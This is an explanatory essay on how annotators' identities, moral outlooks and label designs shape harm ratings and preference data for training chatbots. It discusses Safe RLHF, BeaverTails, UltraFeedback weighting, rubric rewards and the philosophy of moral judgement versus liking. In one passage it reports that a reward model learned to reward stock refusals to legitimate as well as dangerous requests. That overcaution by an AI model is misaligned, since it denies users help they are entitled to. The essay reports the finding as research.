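Two groups can be equally severe overall and still object to different things. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) had 57 volunteers rate YouTube comments about six celebrities in public controversies, from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). The researchers used a moral foundations questionnaire to divide the volunteers into two groups, one of which put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity.

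| Comments about | Less weight on loyalty, authority and purity (41 people) | More weight (16 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tate | 1.78 | 1.66 | +0.12 |
| Ellen DeGeneres | 2.05 | 2.27 | −0.22 |
| All six celebrities | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0 |

A model with one effect for group and one for celebrity assumes that the gap between groups is the same for every celebrity. Here the overall gap is zero, so the model would predict that both groups give Tate the same rating, and likewise DeGeneres. An interaction term lets the gap vary by celebrity. The gap differs by 0.12 − (−0.22) = 0.34 points between these two, which a developer who looked only at the averages would miss.

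The differences are small for a four-point scale. Lo and colleagues report significant differences between the moral groups for four of the six celebrities, but they tested the distribution of ratings, and each person contributed dozens of them. With only 16 people in one group, a few unusually strict volunteers could have produced some of the pattern.

In DIVE, cultural zone didn't improve predictions once the model included demographics, yet Saakyan and colleagues classified 123 of 887 images (13.9%) as culturally sensitive. They sorted countries into four groups by whether their populations lean traditional or secular and whether they stress survival or self-expression. An image counted as sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe. Interactions can also explain how both results hold, because such disagreements can cancel out in the averages if each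 group objects to different images.

In one of the clearest cases, a comment in D3CODE angrily asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would take to wise up. All five people from traditional, self-expressive countries rated it harmful, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Saakyan and colleagues treat such items as dangers that a narrower set of annotators would miss. The comment could also be fair criticism that some people resent, and it's impossible to tell which from the ratings.

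The 13.9% includes much weaker cases, because a group needed only three votes. By the researchers' formula, two "unsafe" votes out of three give a 69% probability that most of that group would object. That was enough to classify an image as sensitive if the other groups clearly considered it safe. Any score above 0 on DIVE's scale also counted as unsafe. A stricter probability threshold reduced the share of sensitive items across the datasets from roughly 10% to about 3%.

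### Whether groups, values or habits explain the differences

Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's moral values or individual rating patterns predicted safety labels better than demographics did. The results from Sap and colleagues fit this, since beliefs about racism predicted ratings of anti-Black posts far better than race did. D3CODE gives more mixed support, because grouping people by moral profile didn't generally produce more distinct groups than grouping them by region.

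Saakyan and colleagues say that demographics can still serve as a useful proxy, since collecting each person's values, or balancing a sample by rating behaviour, is expensive and difficult at scale. In *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023), Wan, Kim and Kang trained a language model to predict how much annotators would disagree about a text. They used five datasets on subjective questions, such as which of two actions is less ethical. Adding details such as annotators' gender, ethnicity and education improved the predictions.

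This shows that demographics contain information, but not necessarily that groups share views. One of the datasets included exact age, ethnicity, gender and politics, which together might identify a single prolific annotator. The model could then learn that person's habits rather than anything about people like them. Testing it only on annotators it had never seen would help show which it had learned.

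Cost is also a weaker argument for relying on demographics in new datasets than in existing ones, which may contain no other information about annotators. Sap and colleagues found associations using a single question for each belief, and such questions would add only a minute or two to an annotator's work. Recruiting a sample balanced by moral outlook is harder, because a developer has to survey people before knowing whom to include.

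Demographics and cultural zones explain little of how severely individual annotators rate. Each reduced the unexplained variation between annotators by about 5% on average across the eight datasets. Li and colleagues' experiment with PluriHarms also suggested that individual differences matter, since a person's earlier ratings improved predictions of their later ones. The remaining variation could come from moral convictions, from using the top of the scale freely, or from reading "harmful" differently, and some answers may not be stable at all.

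Researchers could separate some of these causes by asking the same people to score something with no moral content, such as the sharpness of an image. Someone who gives high scores to everything probably does so out of habit. If raters' moral foundations then accounted for much of the remaining variation in harm ratings, moral outlook would be a better explanation.

Lo and colleagues argue that moral outlook is independent of demographics because they found no significant correlation between moral foundations and gender, age or type of participant (activist, researcher or student). But with 57 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.26 to reach significance, so they could have missed modest links. The group was also quite uniform: 38 were Italian, and 54 belonged to the two youngest generations. In D3CODE's much larger and more varied sample, moral profiles differed noticeably by region.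 Lo and colleagues' results are a good reason not to infer someone's morals from their gender, but they can't show that background and morality are unrelated.

### From harm ratings to choices between responses

None of these studies tested how identity or moral outlook affects a choice between two chatbot responses.

| Source | What people judged | What they were rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Social media posts | Offensiveness and racism |
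| Aroyo and colleagues; Homan and colleagues | Conversations with a chatbot | Several kinds of safety problem |
| Rastogi and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | AI-generated images | Harm to self and to others |
| Davani and colleagues | Social media comments | Offensiveness |
| Lo and colleagues | YouTube comments | Unacceptability |
| Saakyan and colleagues | Items from eight existing datasets | Mostly safety, toxicity or offensiveness |

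PRISM contains preferences as well, but Saakyan and colleagues used its safety ratings.

Some of the findings may not transfer, because a choice in the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the gap between two responses. In Saakyan and colleagues' starting model, ignoring the random term, the gap in harm between responses A and B is

$$H_{iA} - H_{iB} = (\beta_0 + u_i + v_A) - (\beta_0 + u_i + v_B) = v_A - v_B$$

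The person's general severity, *u*, cancels out. If women rated everything slightly more harmful than men did, that alone wouldn't make them choose different responses.

An annotator's severity matters more when one response is plainly harmless. In the vaping example, suppose (with invented figures) that Ruth and a stricter annotator both rate B's harm at 0, but Ruth rates A's harm at 2 and the stricter annotator rates it at 3. If A is 2.5 points better in style and usefulness, and a point of harm cancels a point of either, A leads by 0.5 for Ruth and trails by 0.5 for the other annotator. Ruth would choose A 62% of the time and the stricter annotator 38%. Differences in severity could therefore affect choices between a risky answer and a safe refusal, but hardly affect choices between two equally risky answers, which are common in Anthropic's red-teaming data.

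Disagreements about particular content should carry over better from ratings to choices between responses, because they change how differently an annotator rates the responses. An annotator who sees nothing racist in a slur against Black doctors has one less reason to reject the response that contains it. The best evidence from actual choices is Movva and colleagues' finding that dislike of responses about sustainability varied with annotators' politics and country, although some of those responses were also irrelevant.

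A more direct test would ask the same people to rate two responses separately for harm, then choose between them. If two groups gave different harm ratings but made the same choices, either one group had rated both responses as more harmful by about the same amount, leaving the comparison unchanged, or taste and helpfulness had outweighed the difference. Repeating the test with pairs matched for style and usefulness would show which explanation was right.

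## Collecting and training on separate labels

Researchers at Peking University have collected data that come close to such a test. They asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and for a later dataset they also collected a single overall choice on the same pairs. They then built a training method that keeps the two rankings apart.

### Two rankings for the same responses

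For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) gathered about 17,000 provocative questions, many from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and generated several answers to each. About 70 annotators first labelled each answer, marking it safe only if it raised none of 14 kinds of harm, such as animal abuse and financial crime. They then ranked the answers to each question twice.

The instructions for the helpfulness ranking told annotators to ignore law and morality, because "what is important is to get the job done". If someone asked for help with a crime, annotators were supposed to rank the more detailed and workable plan higher. For the harmlessness ranking, they had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one.

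Judging an answer's helpfulness separately from its safety is unnatural, and annotators on a sister project told its researchers at the start that they found the separation hard to grasp. The BeaverTails annotators still seem to have managed it. When Ji and colleagues trained a reward model on their helpfulness rankings, its scores were only weakly related to whether annotators had labelled an answer safe.

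Annotators also agree somewhat more when they answer separate questions. In the sister project, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators agreed with one another 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. So part of the disagreement over overall preferences comes from people weighing the two qualities differently, but most of it remains when they judge one quality at a time.

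### A reward with a limit on harm

Dai and colleagues trained two models on rankings of this kind. The reward model, *R*, scores helpfulness, and the cost model, *C*, scores harm, so a higher cost means a more harmful response.

Unlike ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, the cost model's scores have a meaningful zero point, which comes from the safe and unsafe labels. The model's penalty for a pair is

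$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

where *y_w* is the more harmful response, *y_l* is the less harmful one, and *s* is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model the ranking. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. In the first round of training, the cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero, and in the next two rounds about 85%.

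The aim of training is then

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le -d$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the language model's response, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and −*d* is a limit that the designers choose. In words, the model should be as helpful as possible on average while keeping its average cost under the limit.

Dai and colleagues had first stated a stricter aim, that no response should have a cost above zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. A limit on the average cost is a weak substitute for a moral prohibition. If the limit is −3, a model can meet it exactly by giving nine very safe answers with a cost of −4 each and one dangerous answer with a cost of +6. Later methods tighten the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that requires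 a high-confidence guarantee of safety and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on harm:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)\Big]$$

The procedure raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. Training favours responses with a high value of *R* − λ*C*. Suppose, with invented figures, that response A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. A scores 3 − λ and B scores 1 + λ, so training favours A when λ is below 1 and B when it is above 1. The favoured response can therefore change during training even though the annotators' judgements have not changed.

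Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, they added new prompts that the previous version had failed on. The share of test responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges' comparisons implied that the final model would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. These results show that the method can improve both qualities together. But they are from 2023 and concern a model with little earlier safety training, so they don't show how much the method would improve a current chatbot.

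### How much of the gain comes from the labels

Both datasets from Peking University include a comparison with merged labels, in which annotators ranked responses on helpfulness and harmlessness combined.

| Dataset and starting model | Helpfulness, merged labels | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, merged labels | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Alpaca-7B | 65.1% | 85.6% | 68.6% | 82.6% |
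| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

*How often the trained model beat its starting version.*

Separate labels did better every time, but by a far smaller margin in the later dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. For that dataset, Ji and colleagues gave annotators AI assistance and guidelines for combining several criteria into one comparison, which may have made the merged labels more consistent.

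Neither comparison isolates the effect of the labels, because the models with separate labels also had the multiplier. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues kept the separate reward and cost models but combined them at a fixed rate, *R* − ν*C*, trying seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Extreme values improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did less well than the multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations. The labels were the same throughout, so some of the improvement came from the training procedure.

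That result is a little surprising, because if training always found the best possible model, a fixed ν equal to the multiplier's final value would give the same result. The multiplier may have helped because it let the penalty for harm change during training, or the seven fixed values may have missed a good one. A cleaner test of the labels would merge each pair of rankings into one label by a fixed rule, then train on the merged and separate labels with the same algorithm.

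### Separate scores that carry the same information

Annotators who rate two qualities separately may still give both the same score. *HelpSteer* (2023) and its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), had annotators score each response on five attributes, including overall helpfulness.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
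| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.94 means that correctness and helpfulness share about 89% of their variation, so a developer who has one score learns little from the other. The two qualities may really go together, because a wrong answer is seldom useful. The correlation could also be a halo effect, in which a rater's opinion of one quality influences their score for the other. Only answers that are correct but useless, or useful despite a mistake, could show which explanation is right.

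HelpSteer2 interprets the low figure for verbosity as a sign that length influenced annotators' views of helpfulness less than before. But Zhang, Wang and their co-workers found that length and detail were the most common source of disagreement in the dataset, so some annotators probably rewarded long answers while others marked them down, and the two effects would cancel out. None of the five attributes concerns harm, so the dataset can't show whether annotators would separate usefulness from moral judgement.

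### UltraFeedback and the return to one label

Even when a dataset has separate scores, developers often merge them before training. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes UltraFeedback, which contains four models' answers to each of about 64,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored every answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. That paper averages the four scores, while *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a separate overall score and divides answers into good and bad at the median.

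The choice of method can determine which answer wins. Suppose someone asks for a herb that will lower their blood pressure by the weekend. Answer A names a herb and a dose but overstates the evidence. Answer B admits that the evidence is weak and offers general advice. The scores, out of 5, are invented.

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Equal weights | Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 |
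|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 | **4.60** |
| Answer B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | **4.25** | 3.80 |

With equal weights, B wins. With weights like the second set, which would suit someone who cares mostly about getting the task done, A wins. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) uses two definitions of a "correct" UltraFeedback answer that produce the same split. One requires at least 4 for both helpfulness and instruction-following, which only A achieves, and the other requires 5 for both honesty and truthfulness, which only B achieves. A popular version of UltraFeedback keeps only one chosen and one rejected answer per instruction, so a model trained on it gets no information that the choice depended on the weights.

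*Helpful or Safe?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, tested which values this version favours by having three existing scorers pick a winner in each of 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, matched the dataset's choice 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. The third scorer, ArmoRM's separate safety score, was learned from BeaverTails and matched the dataset's choice only 45.2% of the time. The paper concludes that the labels are consistent with one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, not a universal standard of quality.

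The conclusion is reasonable, but the third figure is easy to overread. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four points, so 45.2% is only just distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Many of the instructions probably raise no safety issue, and a safety score can't meaningfully rank two answers that both explain how to sort a spreadsheet. The result is better evidence that the labels contain little information about safety than that they regularly reward harm. Going back to the four original scores wouldn't fully solve this, because none of them measures safety. Repeating the test on pairs where one answer is clearly dangerous would be more informative.

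### Who sets the exchange rate

Someone or something has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. When annotators give one overall choice, each of them decides, and may weigh the two differently for every pair. If they instead annotate each quality separately, as Coyne proposes, whoever combines the results has to decide.

In UltraFeedback, the designer picks the weights. Averaging the labels equally is less neutral than it looks, because honesty and truthfulness overlap heavily and counting both gives something like accuracy half of the total. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues set a limit on the harmfulness score, 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, and the training procedure adjusted the penalty for harmfulness to meet it. They never had to specify how much usefulness to give up to prevent one harmful answer, but their choice of limit largely determined it.

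The units make any such rate harder to interpret. A gap in Bradley-Terry scores reflects how reliably annotators pick one response over the other, not how much the difference matters. The gap can be large when everyone agrees that one answer is slightly ruder, and it will be close to zero when people are evenly split over whether an answer does grave harm. A rate of one point of reward for one point of cost therefore trades agreement about usefulness against agreement about harm.

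The order of training can also affect the balance between safety and helpfulness. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models trained first on safety and then on helpfulness kept 94% of their safety improvement, or 90% when the helpfulness training was stronger. The LessWrong post *where do llm values come from* reports a different result for Olmo 3, an open model. Learning from examples made it safer, but the later stage of direct preference optimisation made it less safe. Developers can therefore change how a model trades safety against helpfulness by scheduling the stages differently, even if they never specify the trade-off.

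### How judges settle conflicts between principles

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often these trade-offs arise in two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmless part of HH-RLHF. They used 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For each pair of responses and each principle, GPT-4o picked the response that fitted the principle better, or picked neither.

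At least two principles favoured different responses in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that applied favoured the same response, or none applied. The figure depends on the list of principles, since a longer list creates more chances for conflict. Buyl and colleagues also see a problem with pairs where no principle applies, because annotators then choose without guidance.

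To see how a judge resolves conflicts, the researchers counted how often the judge sided with each principle against each other one. They then fitted a weight *w* to each principle so that

$$P(\text{judge sides with } c \text{ over } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

This has the form of the Bradley-Terry model, but it compares principles instead of responses. Among the human annotators of HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest weights, though no principle won every time. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had the lowest weights, as one would expect from people who had been asked about harm.

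Language models ranked the principles differently from the human annotators. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly put support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o and Claude disagreed with the annotators on the order of over a third of all pairs of principles, and DeepSeek disagreed on more than half. Two reward models trained on the human choices disagreed on only 14% and 21% of pairs. A developer who replaces annotators with a language model therefore also changes how much weight each principle gets relative to the others.

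PKU-SafeRLHF lets researchers compare annotators' overall choices with their separate helpfulness and safety rankings. The order of principles behind the overall choices differed from the order behind the helpfulness ranking on 26% of pairs of principles, and from the order behind the safety ranking on 32%. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators prioritized helpfulness when they had to combine the two. The evidence is weak because each percentage has a standard error of about four points.

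The researchers claim that annotators often use their discretion arbitrarily. When all the relevant principles favoured one response, annotators chose the other in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. But "arbitrary" here means disagreeing with GPT-4o's reading of 21 principles that the annotators had never seen. As the researchers point out, GPT-4o almost never went against a consensus among the principles because it was being compared with its own verdicts. Annotators may also have had good reasons that weren't on the list. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness ranking went against the consensus more often than the safety ranking (20.0% against 14.0%), and people told to rank for usefulness alone would naturally depart from moral principles more often.

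The researchers also used the reward models to train two language models, Llama-3 and Mistral. Afterwards, the models' ordering of principles was no closer to the human one than before. This may be weak evidence about the training's effect, because the researchers tested how the models judge pairs of responses, while the training had changed what the models write.

### Rules and rubrics

Another approach is to divide the standard into a rubric, which is a list of separate rules or criteria. A person or a language model checks a response against each one, and developers calculate the reward from the results. A rubric lets outsiders read the trade-offs, but its designer still has to decide how to combine the results.

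In an early version of this approach, the BeaverTails experiments replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each kind of harm, much as DeepMind had done with Sparrow's rules. When Ji and colleagues used the average of the 14 probabilities as the cost, the trained model beat its starting version on harmlessness 59.1% of the time. Using only the highest probability raised this to 64.5%, still far below the 82.6% achieved with annotators' rankings. Averaging gives a higher cost to a response that touches lightly on several kinds of harm than to one that commits a single serious harm, and Ji and colleagues note that the number of categories a response falls under is a poor measure of how harmful it is. Even with separate labels, choosing a formula to combine them involves a moral judgement about how to weigh the harms.

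More recent systems let developers adjust more parts of the reward model. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a reward model that takes a list of safety categories as part of its input, so that different developers can apply different standards. The paper reports a better balance between safety and helpfulness than reward models with fixed standards. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which concerns models that also read images, describes a reward model that learns separate scores and then a weighted total. A version with a single score learned to reward stock refusals to both dangerous and legitimate requests. Separate scores seem to help the reward model tell those requests apart, though the total still depends on how someone weights the scores.

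A single criterion can also mix different kinds of judgement. A line that rewards "a respectful tone" might lead one judge to mark down swearing, another insults, and a third telling a user that their plan is unfair. Something similar happened when Claude wrote criteria for supportiveness and included validating the user's views. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which builds on Buyl and colleagues' results, argues that the principles people write down can differ significantly from the ones judges enforce. A rubric therefore moves much of the mixing into its wording, its weights and the judge's interpretation. A rubric is still better than a choice between responses with no reasons given, because a critic can object to a particular line and a developer can change it.

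### What remains mixed inside each label

The full BeaverTails instructions combine several kinds of judgement under the label "harmlessness". If two answers seemed about equally safe, annotators had to prefer the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance, less legal risk and less ambiguous wording. They also had to rank an answer with useful advice above a flat refusal, so helpfulness affected the harmlessness ranking. Foul language and strong political opinions counted as unsafe, but a false account of what happened on 6 January 2021 counted as safe because the researchers thought the mistake had no bearing on personal safety, law or morality.

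The helpfulness label has the same problem on a smaller scale. In close cases, annotators had to prefer the more persuasive, specific, credible and influential answer. A confident style can make an answer seem to have all four qualities, so following the instructions can produce a halo effect.

Taste has no ranking of its own, so annotators who care about length or layout can express that preference only through the helpfulness and moral judgement rankings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the priorities people stated in a survey with how they rated AI responses. Length had more weight in the ratings than any other feature, although the survey did not mention it. Even when developers collect separate labels, qualities they did not think to name can still affect those labels.

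The moral judgements in the harmlessness label are also largely the researchers' own. Applicants had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test, and each batch of work had to reach 90% agreement in spot checks. For the first two weeks, the researchers rejected every batch. Some of the worst disagreements were about how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. Agreement improved after the researchers broke their standards down into yes-or-no questions, which also gave annotators less room to judge for themselves.

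In the vaping example, Marta believes it would be wrong to leave the parent without response A's advice on how to read the child's messages, but neither the safety label nor the helpfulness ranking would record this. Under the BeaverTails privacy rules, a chatbot should refuse to give out private information even to relatives, so she would probably have to label response A unsafe. She could still rank it first for helpfulness, but that ranking excludes morality. Developers could capture her belief by asking separately whether it would be wrong for the chatbot to give this answer and whether it would be wrong to withhold it.

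## Whether moral judgement can be separated from liking

Asking annotators whether a reply would be morally wrong to give is useful only if their answers express more than what they like. Philosophers and psychologists have debated for decades whether moral judgement is distinct from liking, but most of them were not writing about chatbots, and they have not all addressed the same question.

Some people want to separate moral judgement from liking as concepts, so that "I dislike this reply" and "this reply is wrong" make different claims even when the same person makes both. Others want to find out which claim a particular person was making by asking her follow-up questions. Developers often have to infer this from stored labels, when they can no longer question the annotators. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. People may confuse the two concepts even if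 the concepts are distinct, and annotators who never confuse them can still give the same label for either reason.

### Two orderings in one person

Economists usually credit a person with a single preference ordering, which is a list of options from best to worst. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave each person two. Subjective preferences are the ones people ordinarily act on, and ethical preferences are the ones they hold when they make themselves impartial. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he argues that rational impartial preferences rank outcomes by average utility:

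$$W(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} U_j(x)$$

Here *n* is the number of people, and *U_j(x)* is a number for how well outcome *x* satisfies the preferences of person *j*.

Suppose a user owes a friend £400. He has the money but would rather spend it on a holiday, so he asks a chatbot for an excuse. Reply A invents a story about a frozen bank account, and reply B suggests telling the friend the truth and paying in instalments. Say, with invented figures, that A is worth 4 to the user and −6 to the friend, while B is worth 1 to the user and 3 to the friend. If the user considers only himself, he prefers A by 3 points. If he is impartial and gives both people equal weight, A averages −1 and B averages 2, so he prefers B by 3 points. He can hold both preferences without contradicting himself.

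Harsanyi builds ethical preferences out of personal ones, so his distinction between them doesn't quite match the one between morality and liking. If everyone concerned dislikes a curt tone, an impartial person will count that against the tone. But averaging over a dataset's annotators doesn't turn their taste into ethics, because Harsanyi's average has to include everyone affected, such as the friend waiting for the £400, who never sees the replies.

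According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), the economist thought the second ordering was an advance, but objected that it gives no basis for choosing when the two orderings conflict. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen argued against the idea that a single ordering could reflect all of a person's interests, welfare, actual choices and view of what should be done. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

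Sen also contrasted sympathy with commitment. An annotator who rejects a cruel joke because the thought of the victim's embarrassment upsets her acts from sympathy, since her own distress motivates her. An annotator who laughs at the joke but still rejects it acts from commitment. Sen proposed representing commitment by ranking a person's own rankings. An annotator might order two replies by how much she enjoys them, by how useful they are and by which one the chatbot ought to give, then rank these orderings by how much she wants to act on them. Her click records which reply she chose but not the orderings behind that choice.

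A defender of the single ordering can answer that the annotator who laughed must, all things considered, have preferred to reject the joke. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "preference": a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, and a judgement that it is better all things considered. If the word means only a disposition to choose, the defender is right by definition, but we can no longer learn from the ordering what she liked or what she thought was right. Sen's argument therefore separates liking from moral judgement and gives a reason to doubt that anyone can recover them from stored labels, but it doesn't provide a way to find out which ordering an annotator used.

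### Turiel's questions

In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began looking for a way to tell moral judgements apart from other judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that he borrowed two marks of a moral rule from philosophers: it applies to everyone in similar circumstances, and no authority can cancel it. His experimenters described, for example, one child pushing another off a swing, and asked whether this was wrong. They then asked whether it would still be wrong at another school, or if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, and asked for the reasons behind the answers.

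Participants usually said that hitting and stealing would be wrong even without a rule against them, because somebody gets hurt. They considered chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name wrong only where the rules prohibited it. Most children drew this distinction by age four, and researchers found the same pattern in several countries and religions.

If an annotator rejects a reply because it gives financial advice, a developer can ask whether the reply would still be wrong if the company had no rule against such advice. The answer would separate the annotator's moral judgement from rule-following.

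In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) doubted that the marks used to tell moral rules from conventional ones would apply beyond schoolyard examples. Earlier researchers had used such examples of harm even when their participants were imprisoned murderers. Kelly and colleagues gave 1,635 people online a scenario from either adult life or the schoolyard, then a modified version of it.

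| Harmful act | Said it was OK when authorities allowed it | Said it was OK when authorities prohibited it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing elite military trainees in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |

Participants' judgements also varied with place and time. About half accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor when the scenario was set 300 years ago, but only about a tenth accepted it on a modern ship. If these are moral judgements, many people let authority or local practice change them.

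However, the authority scenarios vary disobedience as well as permission. A teacher who spanks a pupil against the law and her head teacher's orders is also disobeying. Someone who accepts spanking but objects to disobedience would say "OK" when spanking is allowed and "not OK" when it isn't, without thinking that authority can make harm acceptable.

Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza defended a revised version of Turiel's view, in which harmful acts pass both tests when people condemn them as unjust or as violations of rights. *On the Morality of Harm*, a reply by Stich, Fessler and Kelly, reports that only 16% of participants in Sousa and colleagues' partial replication condemned the modern whipping but accepted the older one, compared with 41% in the original study. The result for military training was identical in both studies. Stich and colleagues argue that the revised view is nearly trivial,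 because anyone who thinks an act violates a right that all people have everywhere must, to be consistent, say that it would be wrong elsewhere, whether or not the act causes harm.

The reply is a stronger objection to Turiel's theory of what morality is about than to his questions. A developer can still use the questions to find out whether an annotator means her verdict to hold for other users and under other company rules, provided she answers consistently. But a verdict can be moral even if it fails this test. Someone who excuses a ship's officer for following the customs of his day is still judging him morally.

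Strong dislike might also pass Turiel's test. In 2002, the philosopher Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. They tended to treat this like a moral offence, condemning it even if the host allowed it. People who were less easily disgusted were more likely to accept it if the host did. If disgust alone can make people condemn an act whatever an authority permits, Turiel's questions can't reliably separate morality from distaste.

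Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment and asked whether anyone was negatively affected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71% said the other guests were. When the researchers measured participants' sensitivity to disgust two weeks before the experiment, it no longer predicted whether they would condemn the act under different social rules, but their ratings of harm did. So if an annotator calls a gory story wrong, it helps to ask whom it would hurt. An answer of "nobody" doesn't settle whether the judgement is moral, since in later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues people gave moral-seeming answers about acts they themselves considered harmless.

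Some critics doubt that moral judgement is a distinctive kind of judgement. Stich (2018), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, concludes that philosophers and psychologists have both failed to define it, and suggests there is no well-motivated way to set its boundary. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, reports that many researchers no longer think moral judgement is distinctive. These critics challenge the concept of moral judgement, but mainly its boundary with other norms, such as etiquette. Rules of etiquette also tell people how they ought to behave, so even if Stich is right, "you shouldn't talk to customers like that" is a different claim from "I didn't enjoy reading it".

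### Words that describe and evaluate

Annotators who explain their choices rarely say "morally wrong". They call a reply rude, respectful or preachy, and these words both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call such concepts thick, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give beauty, humour and health as examples. "Preference" is thin by comparison, because it means only that one option ranks above another.

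One remedy is to split each such word into a description and a verdict. "Preachy" might become "gives moral advice that the user didn't ask for" and "that's bad". People could then agree on the description but disagree about the verdict. A churchgoer who wants help with a sermon, for example, might welcome plenty of moral advice.

"Unrequested moral advice" describes some replies that few people would call "preachy". If someone asks how to word a wedding invitation to an estranged brother, for example, a chatbot might add that a phone call first would be kind. Applying the word "preachy" to new cases requires a sense of when moralising is out of place, which is already an evaluation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about "helpful", which requires a judgement about what someone was trying to do and whether the action helped them do it.

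Calling a reply preachy or rude already evaluates it, but that evaluation can be separate from liking. An annotator can find a reply preachy and enjoy it because she agrees with the sermon, or find one rude and think the user deserved it. Someone can ask her what she meant by "rude" and whether the rudeness made the reply wrong to give, but a reader of the dataset can't learn either from a stored label that says only "disrespectful".

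### Whether people think moral questions have correct answers

If liking and moral judgement differ, people should treat disagreements about them differently. Goodwin and Darley tested this in *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008), mainly on Princeton University students. In their first experiment, 50 students rated how strongly they agreed with various statements and classified each as true, false or an opinion. In the second, 76 students said whether there could be a correct answer about each statement.

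| Statement | Agreement out of 6, first experiment | Called it true, first experiment | Said there could be a correct answer, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is morally bad | 5.77 | 61% | 83% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 5.42 | 36% | 51% |
| Assisted death is permissible, in the case described | 4.36 | 8% | 17% |
| Abortion is permissible, in the case described | 4.12 | 2% | 22% |
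| Driving through a red light is wrong | 5.54 | 80% | 86% |
| Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton | 4.87 | 3% | 17% |

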